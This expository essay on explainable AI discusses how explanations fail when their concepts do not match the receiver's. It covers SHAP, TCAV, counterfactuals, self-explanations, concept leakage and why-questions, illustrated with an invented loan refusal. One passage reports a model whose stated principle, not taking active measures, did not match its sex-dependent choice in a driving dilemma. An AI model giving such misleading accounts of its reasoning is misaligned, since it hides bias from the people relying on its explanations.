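# When AI explanations and their receivers do not share concepts

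## What an AI explanation says and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why or how an AI system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or the label on a photograph. The need for such explanations predates the term, and MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a component that explained its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2026). Modern systems are harder to explain. A large neural network uses millions or billions of internal numbers that no person wrote, so many current methods add a second program to describe the first.

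An AI explanation can fail even when it is true. Every explanation relies on concepts, which are ways of grouping things that a person or a model uses to tell cases apart and draw inferences. The receiver may lack those concepts, have no use for them or reject them. This mismatch is called conceptual disalignment, and how it arises depends a good deal on the kind of explanation and on who receives it.

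### Four kinds of explanation

Much of the field works with feature attribution. A feature is an input variable of a model, such as a pixel or an account balance, and a feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in an output: "your income counted 0.4 in your favour, your missed payment 1.1 against you". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share one form:

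g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is a starting value, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. With all features present, the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's output, or close to it. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in output when feature i is added. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value, provided the features are independent of each other. A SHAP number is therefore always relative to a baseline. A feature with a very large weight gets a contribution of zero if the person is average on it, which is probably not what most people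 would expect "importance" to mean.

For images, attribution produces a number for each pixel, but people don't think in pixels. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed explanations that use higher-level concepts instead, such as "stripes mattered to the label 'zebra'". In their method, TCAV, an analyst collects pictures of striped things (about 30 from a search engine sufficed in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. The analyst runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the internal activity they produce. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the analyst then checks whether shifting the network's internal activity slightly in that direction raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for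 which it does.

Any set of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a quicker way to compute the directions and reports sensible results with both the old technique and the new. "Red" ranked highest for ladybugs and fire engines, and "striped" influenced "zebra". But TCAV can only score concepts that the analyst thought to test.

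A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000 and everything else unchanged. Ideally the change is the smallest one that would reverse the decision. But Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some things about a person are hard or impossible to change, and that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than one.

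Such a statement requires no description of the model's internal workings and makes no claim about causes in the world. The model's decision can depend on income even if income has nothing to do with repayment. Martens and colleagues therefore distinguish asking why the system denied someone credit from asking why that person is not credit-worthy.

The fourth kind is what researchers call a self-explanation, a language model's own account in words, such as "I rated this patient as high-risk mainly because of his age." It is the easiest kind to read and the most contested. Sarkar (2024) denies that these texts are explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process behind the output, and suggests calling them "exoplanations". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, take up his argument that a language model produces the explanation by the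 same process as the answer, with no access to information about that process.

There is some evidence on the other side. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, itself a language model, saw a question (a patient's data, say), the first model's answer, and a second question that differed in one or two details. It predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

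gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An observer that improved from 80% to 86% would have closed 6 of the remaining 20 percentage points, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and 7,000 pairs of questions. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

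But roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. An average gain does not help a person who receives a misleading explanation like this one. These results don't really refute Sarkar, since a text can carry information about a model's behaviour without describing the mechanism behind it, but they make it hard to dismiss self-explanations as empty.

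### Who receives an explanation

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort receivers by what they know and want into four groups: subjects, operators, developers and validators. The text below uses plainer names for these groups and a bank's lending model as the example.

| Receiver | At a bank | Knowledge of the domain | Knowledge of the technology | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
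| Affected person | Loan applicant | Low | Low | Understand, contest or come to trust a decision |
| Professional user | Loan officer | High | Low | Use the output to support a decision |
| Developer | Engineer who builds the model | Low | High | Analyse, debug and improve the model |
| Auditor | Compliance officer | Medium | Medium | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance with rules |

The ratings are rough judgements, and other researchers would fill in some cells differently. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) says that model engineers have informed judgement about the domain as well as the technology, but that even domain experts may not know every feature a model uses. One person can also hold several of these roles, for instance when a developer helps with an audit. Affected people may also have help. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023),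 which derives its audiences from legal requirements, groups them with the consumers' and workers' organisations that represent them. An organisation that takes up an applicant's complaint might understand an explanation that she does not.

Purposes also differ within a group. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims an affected person may have, which are to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. These aims call for different information. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whether the bank used a wrong figure or one it should not have used. If she only wants the loan next year, she needs to know which of her circumstances would make a difference, and she may not care much whether the model is fair. The loan officer has to decide in each case whether to follow the model,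 while developers and auditors mostly care about how it behaves over many cases.

Each purpose can be thought of as a question. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that one can define explanations of AI systems as answers to users' questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, lists the usual types: how, why, why not, what if, and how to. A feature attribution addresses "why", while a counterfactual is closer to "how to".

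Dhar and colleagues recommend different methods depending on the receiver: counterfactuals for affected people, professional users and auditors, and feature attributions for developers and auditors. They base this on earlier research and design principles, and it seems a sensible default. But it doesn't establish whether a particular counterfactual, worded a particular way, will work for a given receiver.

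### Faithfulness and fit

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, regardless of who receives it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a complex model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. One proxy is the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues. Another is to delete the words that an explanation highlights and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the deletion test suits language models, which sometimes still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed.

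The literature usually pairs faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either one without the other. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model.

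A receiver can find an explanation plausible and understand very little of it. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a lay person who is convinced by a medical explanation because it is full of technical terms, where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. The problem is that the explanation does not fit its receiver. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the receiver's mental model, and they add that this depends on the receiver's goal and circumstances. Taken literally, the definition would favor explanations that confirm a receiver's false beliefs. It is safer to judge fit by the concepts an explanation relies on. The receiver should have these concepts, need them for her purpose and accept them as grounds. She may well learn something surprising from an explanation that fits in this way.

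An explanation can be faithful to the model but unsuited to its receiver, or unfaithful whoever receives it. One credit-scoring example from Martens and colleagues is an explanation that cites "employment stability" although the model doesn't use it. That explanation is bad for everybody. In another example, a bank gives a non-technical applicant a SHAP explanation as the reason for a refusal. The same numbers might be just what the bank's own engineers want. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) similarly distinguishes system-specific from user-specific failures. One can test faithfulness by running the model, but only the receivers can show how they understand an explanation. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that differences in experience and expertise may lead them to understand it in a way nobody intended.

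One objection to treating faithfulness and fit as separate problems is that some of what looks like poor fit may really be poor faithfulness. It draws on *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a second model's explanation of a truly opaque model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful explanation would mean the first model was no longer opaque. The objection has force against explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, but less against modest ones. One can check a counterfactual, for example, by changing the input and running the model again. Still, real cases tend to mix both problems, so the simplest way to study fit alone is to make up a case in which faithfulness is beyond doubt.

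### A refused loan

Here is such a case, entirely invented. A woman applies to her bank for a loan. She owes 4,000 euros on a credit card with a limit of 5,000 euros. The bank's model refuses the loan, and she asks why. The bank could give her any of six answers, and by stipulation all six are true of the model:

- (A) "Our model was tested on two million past loans."
- (B) "Your revolving utilisation of 0.8 moved the log-odds by −0.9."
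- (C) "Your financial behaviour."
- (D) A table of 214 feature contributions.
- (E) "Your neighbourhood stability score was low."
- (F) "With a card balance of 1,500 euros you would have got the loan."

In (B), revolving utilisation is the share of a credit limit that a customer is using, here 4,000 divided by 5,000. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of repayment, which are the probability that the customer repays divided by the probability that she does not. A fall of 0.9 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 0.41, so odds of 4 to 1 would drop to about 1.6 to 1.

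(B) and (F) can rest on the same fact, though they look quite different. Suppose that the model is linear, that the card balance enters it only through utilisation, that utilisation has a weight of −1.8 and that the average applicant's utilisation is 0.3. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models then gives a contribution of −1.8 × (0.8 − 0.3) = −0.9, which is (B). With a balance of 1,500 euros, her utilisation would equal the average of 0.3, so the contribution would be zero and her log-odds would be 0.9 higher. If she missed the bank's cut-off by less than 0.9, she would have got the loan, which is (F).

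The two answers are not interchangeable, though. (F) depends on the bank's cut-off, which nobody could work out from (B), and it leaves out how much utilisation contributed to the score.

*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, contains a similar pair. A credit system put an applicant in the "bad credit class" under a rule with five conditions, one of them a checking-account value of at most 0.16. The matching counterfactual rule puts the applicant in the "good credit class" if that value rises above 0.50 and everything else stays the same. Both rules depend on the checking account, and both use numbers without a currency. A counterfactual can evidently be as remote from an applicant's way of thinking as a table of contributions. (F) differs from that rule because someone at the invented bank converted utilisation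 into euros.

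## When an explanation and its receiver do not share concepts

Conceptual disalignment occurs when the concepts an explanation relies on differ from those its receiver has, needs or accepts by enough to matter for the receiver's purpose. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who talk about an apple and understand each other easily, although one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. Their difference is harmless, so it doesn't count as disalignment.

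Rane and colleagues mainly want AI systems to understand the world in the same concepts as people, and they argue that this has to come before any attempt to give the systems human values. They are concerned with the concepts inside the system, which can differ from the concepts used in an explanation of it. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" based on the snow behind the wolves in its pictures. If a designer explains one of its outputs with "it recognised the shape of the animal", the explanation is unfaithful. "It reacted to the snow" is true and anyone can follow it, although no person would identify wolves that way. So a model can group things in ways that no person does and still have an explanation that uses concepts its receiver shares.

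### Forms and effects

In the simplest case, the receiver lacks a concept that the explanation uses. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of "intraepithelial", a notion that may be essential to a doctor and gibberish to a patient. The refused applicant in the invented loan case is in the patient's position when she reads that her revolving utilisation moved the log-odds, and she knows that she doesn't understand. People don't always notice when they lack a concept. Rane and colleagues recall that young children who watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass contains more. These children lack the concept of volume. A child who hears "there is just as much in this one" probably thinks the adult is wrong and doesn't feel that he has missed anything.

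A mismatch is harder to notice when both sides use the same word with different meanings. In another of Rane and colleagues' examples, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist both speak of "motion", but the Aristotelian's theory of motion explains changes of quality, while the Newtonian's explains projectiles. AI explanations are prone to this problem because many of their words are names a designer gave to columns of numbers. Answer (E) in the loan case is "Your neighbourhood stability score was low." The bank may be measuring how often people in the applicant's district move house, while she thinks the score is about burglaries. She has an everyday meaning for every word in the sentence, so she has no reason to ask what the score measures.

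An explanation can also divide a subject more or less finely than its receiver does. The applicant may think in terms of five or six things, but answer (C), "Your financial behaviour", combines her card balance, missed payments and savings into one category, and answer (D) divides her application into 214 parts.

A receiver may also understand a concept but not accept it. If the bank explained how it calculates neighbourhood stability, the applicant might follow every step and still deny that her neighbours' house moves should affect her loan. A better definition of the term would not resolve her objection. *Conceptual Misalignment in XAI*, a preprint built around a case of harbour monitoring, treats all such misalignments as fundamentally conflicts between the assumptions of different fields and their claims to authority. This describes the dispute over neighbourhood stability well, but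 it seems a poor account of the difficulty facing a patient who has never seen the word "intraepithelial".

Finally, a receiver can understand and accept a concept but not need it. The applicant would understand everything in answer (A), about the two million past loans, and would not want to dispute it. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) requires an explanation to address the particular puzzle that made the receiver ask, and the applicant's puzzle was not about testing.

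These differences have three effects on a receiver: irrelevance, unintelligibility and questionability. Researchers have mostly reported these failures under other names. Answer (A) is irrelevant to the applicant. An explanation is unintelligible to her if it uses a concept she lacks. It is also unintelligible if it uses a word with two meanings and she lacks the intended one, though in that case she doesn't feel puzzled. An explanation that uses a concept she rejects is questionable. Differences of grain do not all have the same effect. "Your financial behaviour" is easy to understand but too coarse to tell her what to change, so it is irrelevant, while very fine detail can be irrelevant or unintelligible, depending on the details.

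The effects depend on both the explanation and the person receiving it, and they can change. The applicant may find answer (E) unintelligible on Monday, when she thinks it is about burglaries, and questionable on Tuesday, after someone at the bank has told her what it means.

### Failures of other kinds

An explanation can fail its receiver for reasons other than its concepts. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* describes several, including system-specific failures, which are technical. An explanation is misleading if the model's prediction is wrong or if the explanation is unfaithful to the model. It is contradictory if its parts conflict, if similar cases get different explanations, or if two explanation methods disagree. Two faithful methods can still disagree because they rest on different assumptions.

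The user-specific failures remain when the prediction is accurate and the explanation faithful. They come in three sorts:

- mismatch, where the explanation is not of the type, scope or complexity the user wanted;
- counterintuitive explanations, whose content contradicts what an expert already knows;
- biased inferences, where a cognitive bias distorts the reading.

Mismatch covers irrelevance and much of unintelligibility, since it includes explanations meant for engineers that reach lay people. Counterintuitive explanations overlap with questionability, but the typology limits them to expert users, whereas the applicant needs no expertise to object to neighbourhood stability. Biased inferences mostly have nothing to do with concepts. For example, the paper lists a bias towards finding long explanations more plausible than short ones, and someone with this bias may share every concept in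 both.

The split handles mismatched concepts poorly, because a mismatch is a relation between system and user and belongs to neither alone. The paper classes unstable explanations as a system failure but concedes that instability can also come from the user, or from both together. Users expect similar cases to have similar explanations, but their idea of similarity may differ from the one the model uses. Two colleagues with the same job, salary and debts, who see their cases as alike, might apply for the same loan and get quite different explanations because one has a much higher card limit. Calling a failure user-specific also suggests that the user ought to change, when it may be easier to change the explanation.

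Unfaithfulness is, in principle, the easiest of the related problems to separate from disalignment. Marconato and colleagues distinguish the numbers inside the model, the concepts in the explanation, and the concepts of the receiver. Faithfulness concerns how the explanation's concepts relate to the model's numbers, and alignment concerns how they relate to the receiver's concepts. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* recommends checking faithfulness first, which is sensible because there is little point in testing how well people understand a false explanation.

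Information overload is a matter of quantity. A complete explanation of a loan decision would include every change to the application that would have reversed it, and *Adequate and fair explanations* points out that this may be more than a person can grasp. With 214 features, there are 214 ways to change one and 22,791 ways to change two, even if each feature has only one alternative value. The applicant could understand each change on its own, so leaving some out reduces the overload. Leaving things out does not help an applicant who lacks a concept. "Your revolving utilisation moved the log-odds" is already short, but an applicant who doesn't know what those terms mean still can't understand it.

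Even a person who shares all of an explanation's concepts can infer too much from it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that earlier studies found users generalising from the explanation of one case to beliefs about the whole model.

People can also differ only in wording. If one speaker gives temperatures in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, they may need a conversion, but they never disagree about which of two objects is hotter. A workable test is that two people have different concepts if they would ever sort a case differently or draw a different conclusion from it. By this test, "card balance" and "what you owe on your card" are the same concept, but "revolving utilisation" is a different one because it also depends on the credit limit.

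### The receiver as an outside observer

Marconato and colleagues turn this kind of test into a formal definition. In their model, a machine and a person receive the same inputs, such as pictures. The machine turns each picture into a set of internal numbers, and the person turns it into her own concepts, such as an object's colour and shape. These concepts need not match the real causes of what she sees, as long as she names her concepts and uses them to talk to others. For example, the ripeness of an apple has biological causes that most people know nothing about, so they judge it by redness instead.

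For an explanation to work, the names of a person's concepts must keep their meaning when applied to the machine's variables. Marconato and colleagues describe this as a sort of game. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the knob for colour and watches the display. If she can tell which variable responds, and how, she names it "colour". Developers approximate this by using pictures in which people have labelled each object's colour and shape, and looking for variables that match the labels.

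Name transfer is reliable if each machine variable that appears in explanations has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(H, N)

where Mⱼ is the machine variable, H is the one human concept that goes with it, N is random noise and μⱼ is the function that links them. The definition has two conditions. As long as H stays fixed, changes to the person's other concepts must leave Mⱼ as it is. And as H increases, the expected value of Mⱼ must always rise or always fall.

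The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, a property researchers have often linked to interpretability. Marconato and colleagues show that it is not enough. Suppose a variable depends only on an object's size, but its value is 0.5 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.1 for large ones. The variable is perfectly disentangled because only size affects it. But if an object grows from small to medium to large, a receiver who is told that "size" went from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.1 will conclude that the object grew and then shrank. The second condition rules this out, so alignment is a stronger requirement than disentanglement.

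The definition also shows the problem with labelling utilisation "your card debt", which would violate the first condition. The applicant has separate concepts of her balance and her limit, and changing either one changes utilisation. If she reduces her balance from 4,000 euros to 1,500 and her limit stays at 5,000, utilisation falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If her balance stays at 4,000 and her limit rises from 5,000 to 8,000, utilisation falls to 0.5. With the invented model's weight of −1.8 and average of 0.3, this second change shrinks the contribution to her log-odds from −0.9 to −0.36, even though she has not repaid anything.

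Banning all such mixtures would be too strict, and Marconato and colleagues offer a looser definition. A group of machine variables may blend several human concepts as long as the concepts belong together and the person can foresee how the variables will react. For example, a machine may record an object's position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks of left, right, up and down. A mixture of "nose shape" and "sky colour" would not meet the definition. Balance and limit go together well enough, since most people can work out a share of a limit once someone tells them that this is what counts. Nobody can tell from the mathematics what a given person can foresee, and Marconato and colleagues leave that to user studies.

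Even naming every variable correctly may not be enough if the person's concepts affect one another. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. If a machine represents temperature and colour correctly but treats them as independent, a person who reasons from its variables will draw wrong conclusions. Answer (F) carries the same risk because it assumes that only the applicant's card balance changes. That assumption is false if she pays down the balance from her savings and the model also counts savings.

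### Concept leakage

The first condition can fail in a way that is hard to see. In concept leakage, a variable with a clear name also carries information about something else. Suppose that a machine sorts objects that are either round or square and either red or green, all four combinations being equally likely, and that a designer has labelled one of its variables "shape". It gives these readings:

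| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Square | 0.3 | 0.1 |

We can test the variable by holding shape fixed and checking whether colour changes its reading. Round objects have an average reading of 0.8. Setting the colour to red raises this to 0.9 and setting it to green lowers it to 0.7, a shift of 0.1 either way. Square objects average 0.2, and the shift is also 0.1. If the variable were aligned with shape, the shift would be zero. If we hold colour fixed and set the shape instead, the shift is 0.3. The variable therefore follows shape more than colour, so "shape" is the better of the two names, but colour still affects the reading. A receiver who learns that the "shape" reading rose from 0.7 to 0.9 might suppose that the second object was rounder, when both objects were round and the second was red instead of green.

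Developers usually check how well a machine's concepts match people's annotations, which would miss this problem. Here, every reading above 0.5 belongs to a round object and every reading below 0.5 to a square one, so the variable scores 100% for accuracy. Marconato and colleagues warn that this kind of accuracy is not enough to reveal leakage.

They measure leakage by asking how much better one can predict something from a variable that should be of no help. Let the task be to guess an object's colour. Someone who knows nothing about the object is right half the time. Someone who sees the "shape" reading is always right, because 0.9 and 0.3 occur only with red objects and 0.7 and 0.1 only with green ones. In their formula, leakage is the difference in average log-likelihood between the best informed and the best uninformed predictor:

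log₂(1) − log₂(½) = 1 bit

A property with two equally likely values carries only one bit of information, so a shift of 0.1 that a person might dismiss as noise fully reveals the colour.

This matters because some models base their outputs on such variables. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a set of named concepts and then calculates its output from these alone, which is supposed to guarantee a faithful explanation. But if the "shape" variable also contains information about colour, the output can depend on colour while the explanation attributes it to shape. Similarly, if a lender's "payment history" variable contained information about applicants' nationality, the lender's model could discriminate by nationality without any of its explanations mentioning it.

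Leakage occurs in trained networks. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned to identify the shape and size of a white figure in simple computer-generated pictures. The training examples were fully annotated, and the figure was always in the centre. The experimenters then moved the figure towards the corners and tried to predict whether it was closer to the top right or the bottom left, using only the network's "shape" and "size" variables. They did better than chance, although neither shape nor size has anything to do with position. Position had never varied in training, so the network had never had to separate it from shape. In another case, a model told cats from dogs using "tail" and "fur", which both animals have.

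Earlier researchers blamed the second kind of leakage on using a continuous number for a yes-or-no concept, which leaves room for extra information. Marconato and colleagues instead blame a failure to separate relevant from irrelevant properties. They prove that aligned variables cannot leak when the concepts can be changed independently of each other.

The same restriction limits how alignment can be measured. One method fits a linear formula that predicts the human concepts from the machine's variables, then checks that each variable helps to predict only one concept. This method can miss good matches that are nonlinear. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately, but in 2023 they found no existing measure suitable for concepts that influence one another. Income, savings and debts influence one another, so in lending the definition is currently easier to apply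 than the measures.

The definition also does not cover whether a receiver needs or accepts a concept. The applicant could learn to predict her neighbourhood stability score perfectly, and win the name transfer game, without agreeing that the bank should use the score.

### Frames built for a task

Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give a broader account in *Alignment Games*, a study of people and AI systems that make something together. Someone asks for a poster that is "visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable reading of the words. Subramonyam and colleagues conclude that people put together a definition of such a concept for the occasion, from the situation, their goals and what they remember, rather than looking up a fixed one.

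They call the result a situated conceptual frame and write it as a list of parts. It contains the attributes that seem relevant (for the poster, colour or amount of text), the values each could take and the preferred ones, the relations between attributes, the constraints on what may go together, the goals to aim for, the importance of each part, and the broader framing of the task. Two frames can diverge in seven places. Applying this to a refused loan is a stretch, because the applicant and the bank are not making anything together, but it works surprisingly well. Let the concept be "a reliable borrower", with made-up entries as before:

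| Place of divergence | In the bank's model | In the applicant's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Include neighbourhood stability | Do not include it |
| Values | Utilisation of 0.8 is high | Anything below the limit is fine |
| Relations | A higher card limit lowers utilisation and helps | A higher limit is a temptation and hurts |
| Constraints | The balance can fall while all else stays the same | She can only repay out of her savings |
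| Goals | As few defaults as possible | A fair chance for every honest person |
| Importance | Utilisation outweighs ten years of punctual payment | Punctual payment outweighs utilisation |
| Framing | A forecast from the records of past customers | A judgement of her character |

Subramonyam and colleagues allow frames to differ and look at whether the differences affect the task. A small difference about something critical can do more damage than a large one about something peripheral. If the applicant only wants the loan next year, she has to know which balance would qualify her and whether she can reach it, so values and constraints matter most. Answer (F) addresses the values. She can still get the loan while believing that the bank misjudged her character. If she wants to contest the refusal, attributes, importance and framing matter most, and (F) is of little use.

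The parts also depend on each other. Once the applicant learns that a higher limit counts in her favour, she may ask for one instead of repaying anything, so her savings no longer constrain her. That may be rational under the model's rules, but it is not what the bank hoped to encourage.

This account covers more than the name transfer game does. Differences over attributes, importance and framing can make an explanation questionable even when its meaning is clear, and an attribute with no bearing on the task makes it irrelevant. Subramonyam and colleagues developed the account from the literature and more than 200 hours of discussion, rather than from an experiment, and tested versions against breakdowns reported for earlier systems. They present it as a vocabulary for designers and also use it to classify the moves that repair a divergence, but it does not measure how far apart two frames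 are. Somebody else might well have identified five places where frames can diverge, or nine. In their account, the frame of an AI system describes how it currently interprets the task, without assuming that the system has human-like concepts or that the description reveals its inner state.

### Whether explanation needs shared concepts

All of this assumes that explanation depends on shared concepts, an assumption that Marconato and colleagues themselves heavily qualify. They note that small differences in meaning are unlikely to do much harm, since people often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean. Only the concepts used in an explanation have to match, and only for the values that occur. If a model sorts apples by ripeness, its concept of red has to match people's, but its concept of blue perhaps never does. They also admit that a receiver can share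 every concept and still misunderstand an explanation through inattention, confusion or overload.

Esposito (2023) goes further in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*. She follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people build their own thoughts in response to what others say and never have access to anyone else's. When someone asks a colleague to explain a decision, the colleague restates what he said or did and adds details suited to the person who asked, without disclosing how his neurons worked. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. She sees no reason to demand more of a machine, and she accepts explanations that draw on different information from what the machine used.

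*Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) makes a similar argument, drawing on the philosopher Karen Barad. On this view, explanations emerge from the interplay of model, data, tools, interpreters and social setting, rather than already existing inside the model.

Two people share a concept to the extent that they sort cases alike and draw the same conclusions. They can do this without access to each other's thoughts, which Esposito is surely right to say nobody needs. One can check for a shared concept from the outside, as the name transfer game does, without assuming anything about what goes on in the person's head. Esposito relies on something similar when she says that language and other social structures normally provide enough coordination for communication to go on. That coordination is most of what an explanation designer needs, but it may be missing when one side of the exchange is a column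 of numbers with a label.

Esposito's criterion of success is open to a second criticism. Suppose the applicant takes "neighbourhood stability" to mean a low crime rate, and writes back to the bank that her street has not had a burglary for years. She has responded, objected and elaborated, so by Esposito's criterion the explanation succeeded. Yet her objection has nothing to do with the figure that counted against her. Esposito wants explanations to let people contest decisions, and points to the European data protection rules that give them this right. An objection can contest a decision only if it concerns what the system used, and this requires the applicant and the bank to mean roughly the same thing by "neighbourhood stability".

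A philosopher might object that one can never establish that an explanation and its receiver share concepts. Rane and colleagues recall W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and everything the linguist observes will fit both. They conclude that fluent language does not prove shared concepts, and that people and machines need a shared conceptual structure underneath. But the same argument applies to that structure, because the evidence for it would be just as ambiguous. This is probably not a problem for explanations, since two meanings that agree in every case the receiver will ever meet cannot mislead her. Burglaries and house moves do differ in cases she could meet, and a few streets with many house moves and no crime would be enough to tell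 them apart.

Esposito's best defence is that the conversation would continue. The bank would write back that the score has nothing to do with burglaries, and the applicant would correct her idea of it. Rane and colleagues agree that people keep adjusting their concepts to each other as they talk, and want machines to be able to do the same. In a conversation, an explanation can start from a rather poor match between concepts. But after a refusal letter, the exchange continues only if the applicant writes back, and she may see no reason to if she believes she has understood it.

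## Explanations that answer another question (irrelevance)

In the invented loan case, answer (A), that the bank tested its model on two million past loans, doesn't answer the applicant's question. That question takes some care to work out, because "Why did you turn me down?" can mean several things.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. He described such a question by three things:

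Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact the question is about. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. The person asking wants to know why P is the case and the others are not. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a true statement that stands in relation R to P and X.

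For the applicant, P is the refusal, X contains refusal and approval, and R picks out facts about her application that made a difference to the model's output. The size of the bank's test is not one of them. (A) would still be true if the bank had approved her, and it is true of every customer who got a loan, so it can't explain why the bank refused her instead of approving her.

An answer can pass this check and still be irrelevant. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant that its algorithm produced a "no". Unlike (A), this is true only of people the bank turned down. It may be a reason, but they compare it to telling a child "Because I said so". The applicant wanted to know what in her application led to the "no".

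### The unspoken contrast

Suppose the applicant means "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" Then (F), that she would have got the loan with a card balance of 1,500 euros, is a good answer. Now suppose her neighbour got a loan from the same bank last week, and she means "Why him and not me?" His application is the same as hers, including the card balance of 4,000 euros, except that his card limit is 10,000 euros and hers is 5,000.

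His utilisation is therefore 0.4, and hers is 0.8. With the invented model's weight of −1.8 and average of 0.3, utilisation contributes −1.8 × (0.4 − 0.3) = −0.18 to his log-odds and −0.9 to hers, a difference of 0.72. If she missed the cut-off by 0.6, this difference is the whole reason he got the loan and she didn't. (F) is still true, but it would baffle her as an answer to this question, because he owes as much as she does. She needs to be told that his limit is twice as high.

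People seldom say which contrast they have in mind when they ask why. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that that's where the money is. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce an experiment on how listeners work out the unstated contrast.

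Their 200 participants read 15 short scenes. One group said what a questioner meant by questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?", choosing from three contrasts. Three other groups chose among the corresponding events. One picked what could happen next, another picked what was closest to what had happened, and the last picked what could have happened instead. The last group's choices best predicted the contrasts the first group inferred, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. So listeners seem to infer the contrast from what they think could have happened instead, once they know the outcome.

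Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama 3.1 70B picked the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two small models did so in 6 and 5 scenes, where guessing would yield about 5. Newer models may well do better. For now, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why something happened may need to state the contrast.

A bank writing a refusal letter has a harder task than these participants because it must guess the contrast before anyone has asked, with no list of three options to choose from. Counterfactual explanations such as (F) have an advantage here. They state the outcome they compare the refusal with, so the applicant can at least see which question the bank has answered.

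### Who decides what is relevant

Van Fraassen let context determine the relevance relation. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. But in a story he told, a man chose a tower's height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace, and so the shadow's length explains the tower's height.

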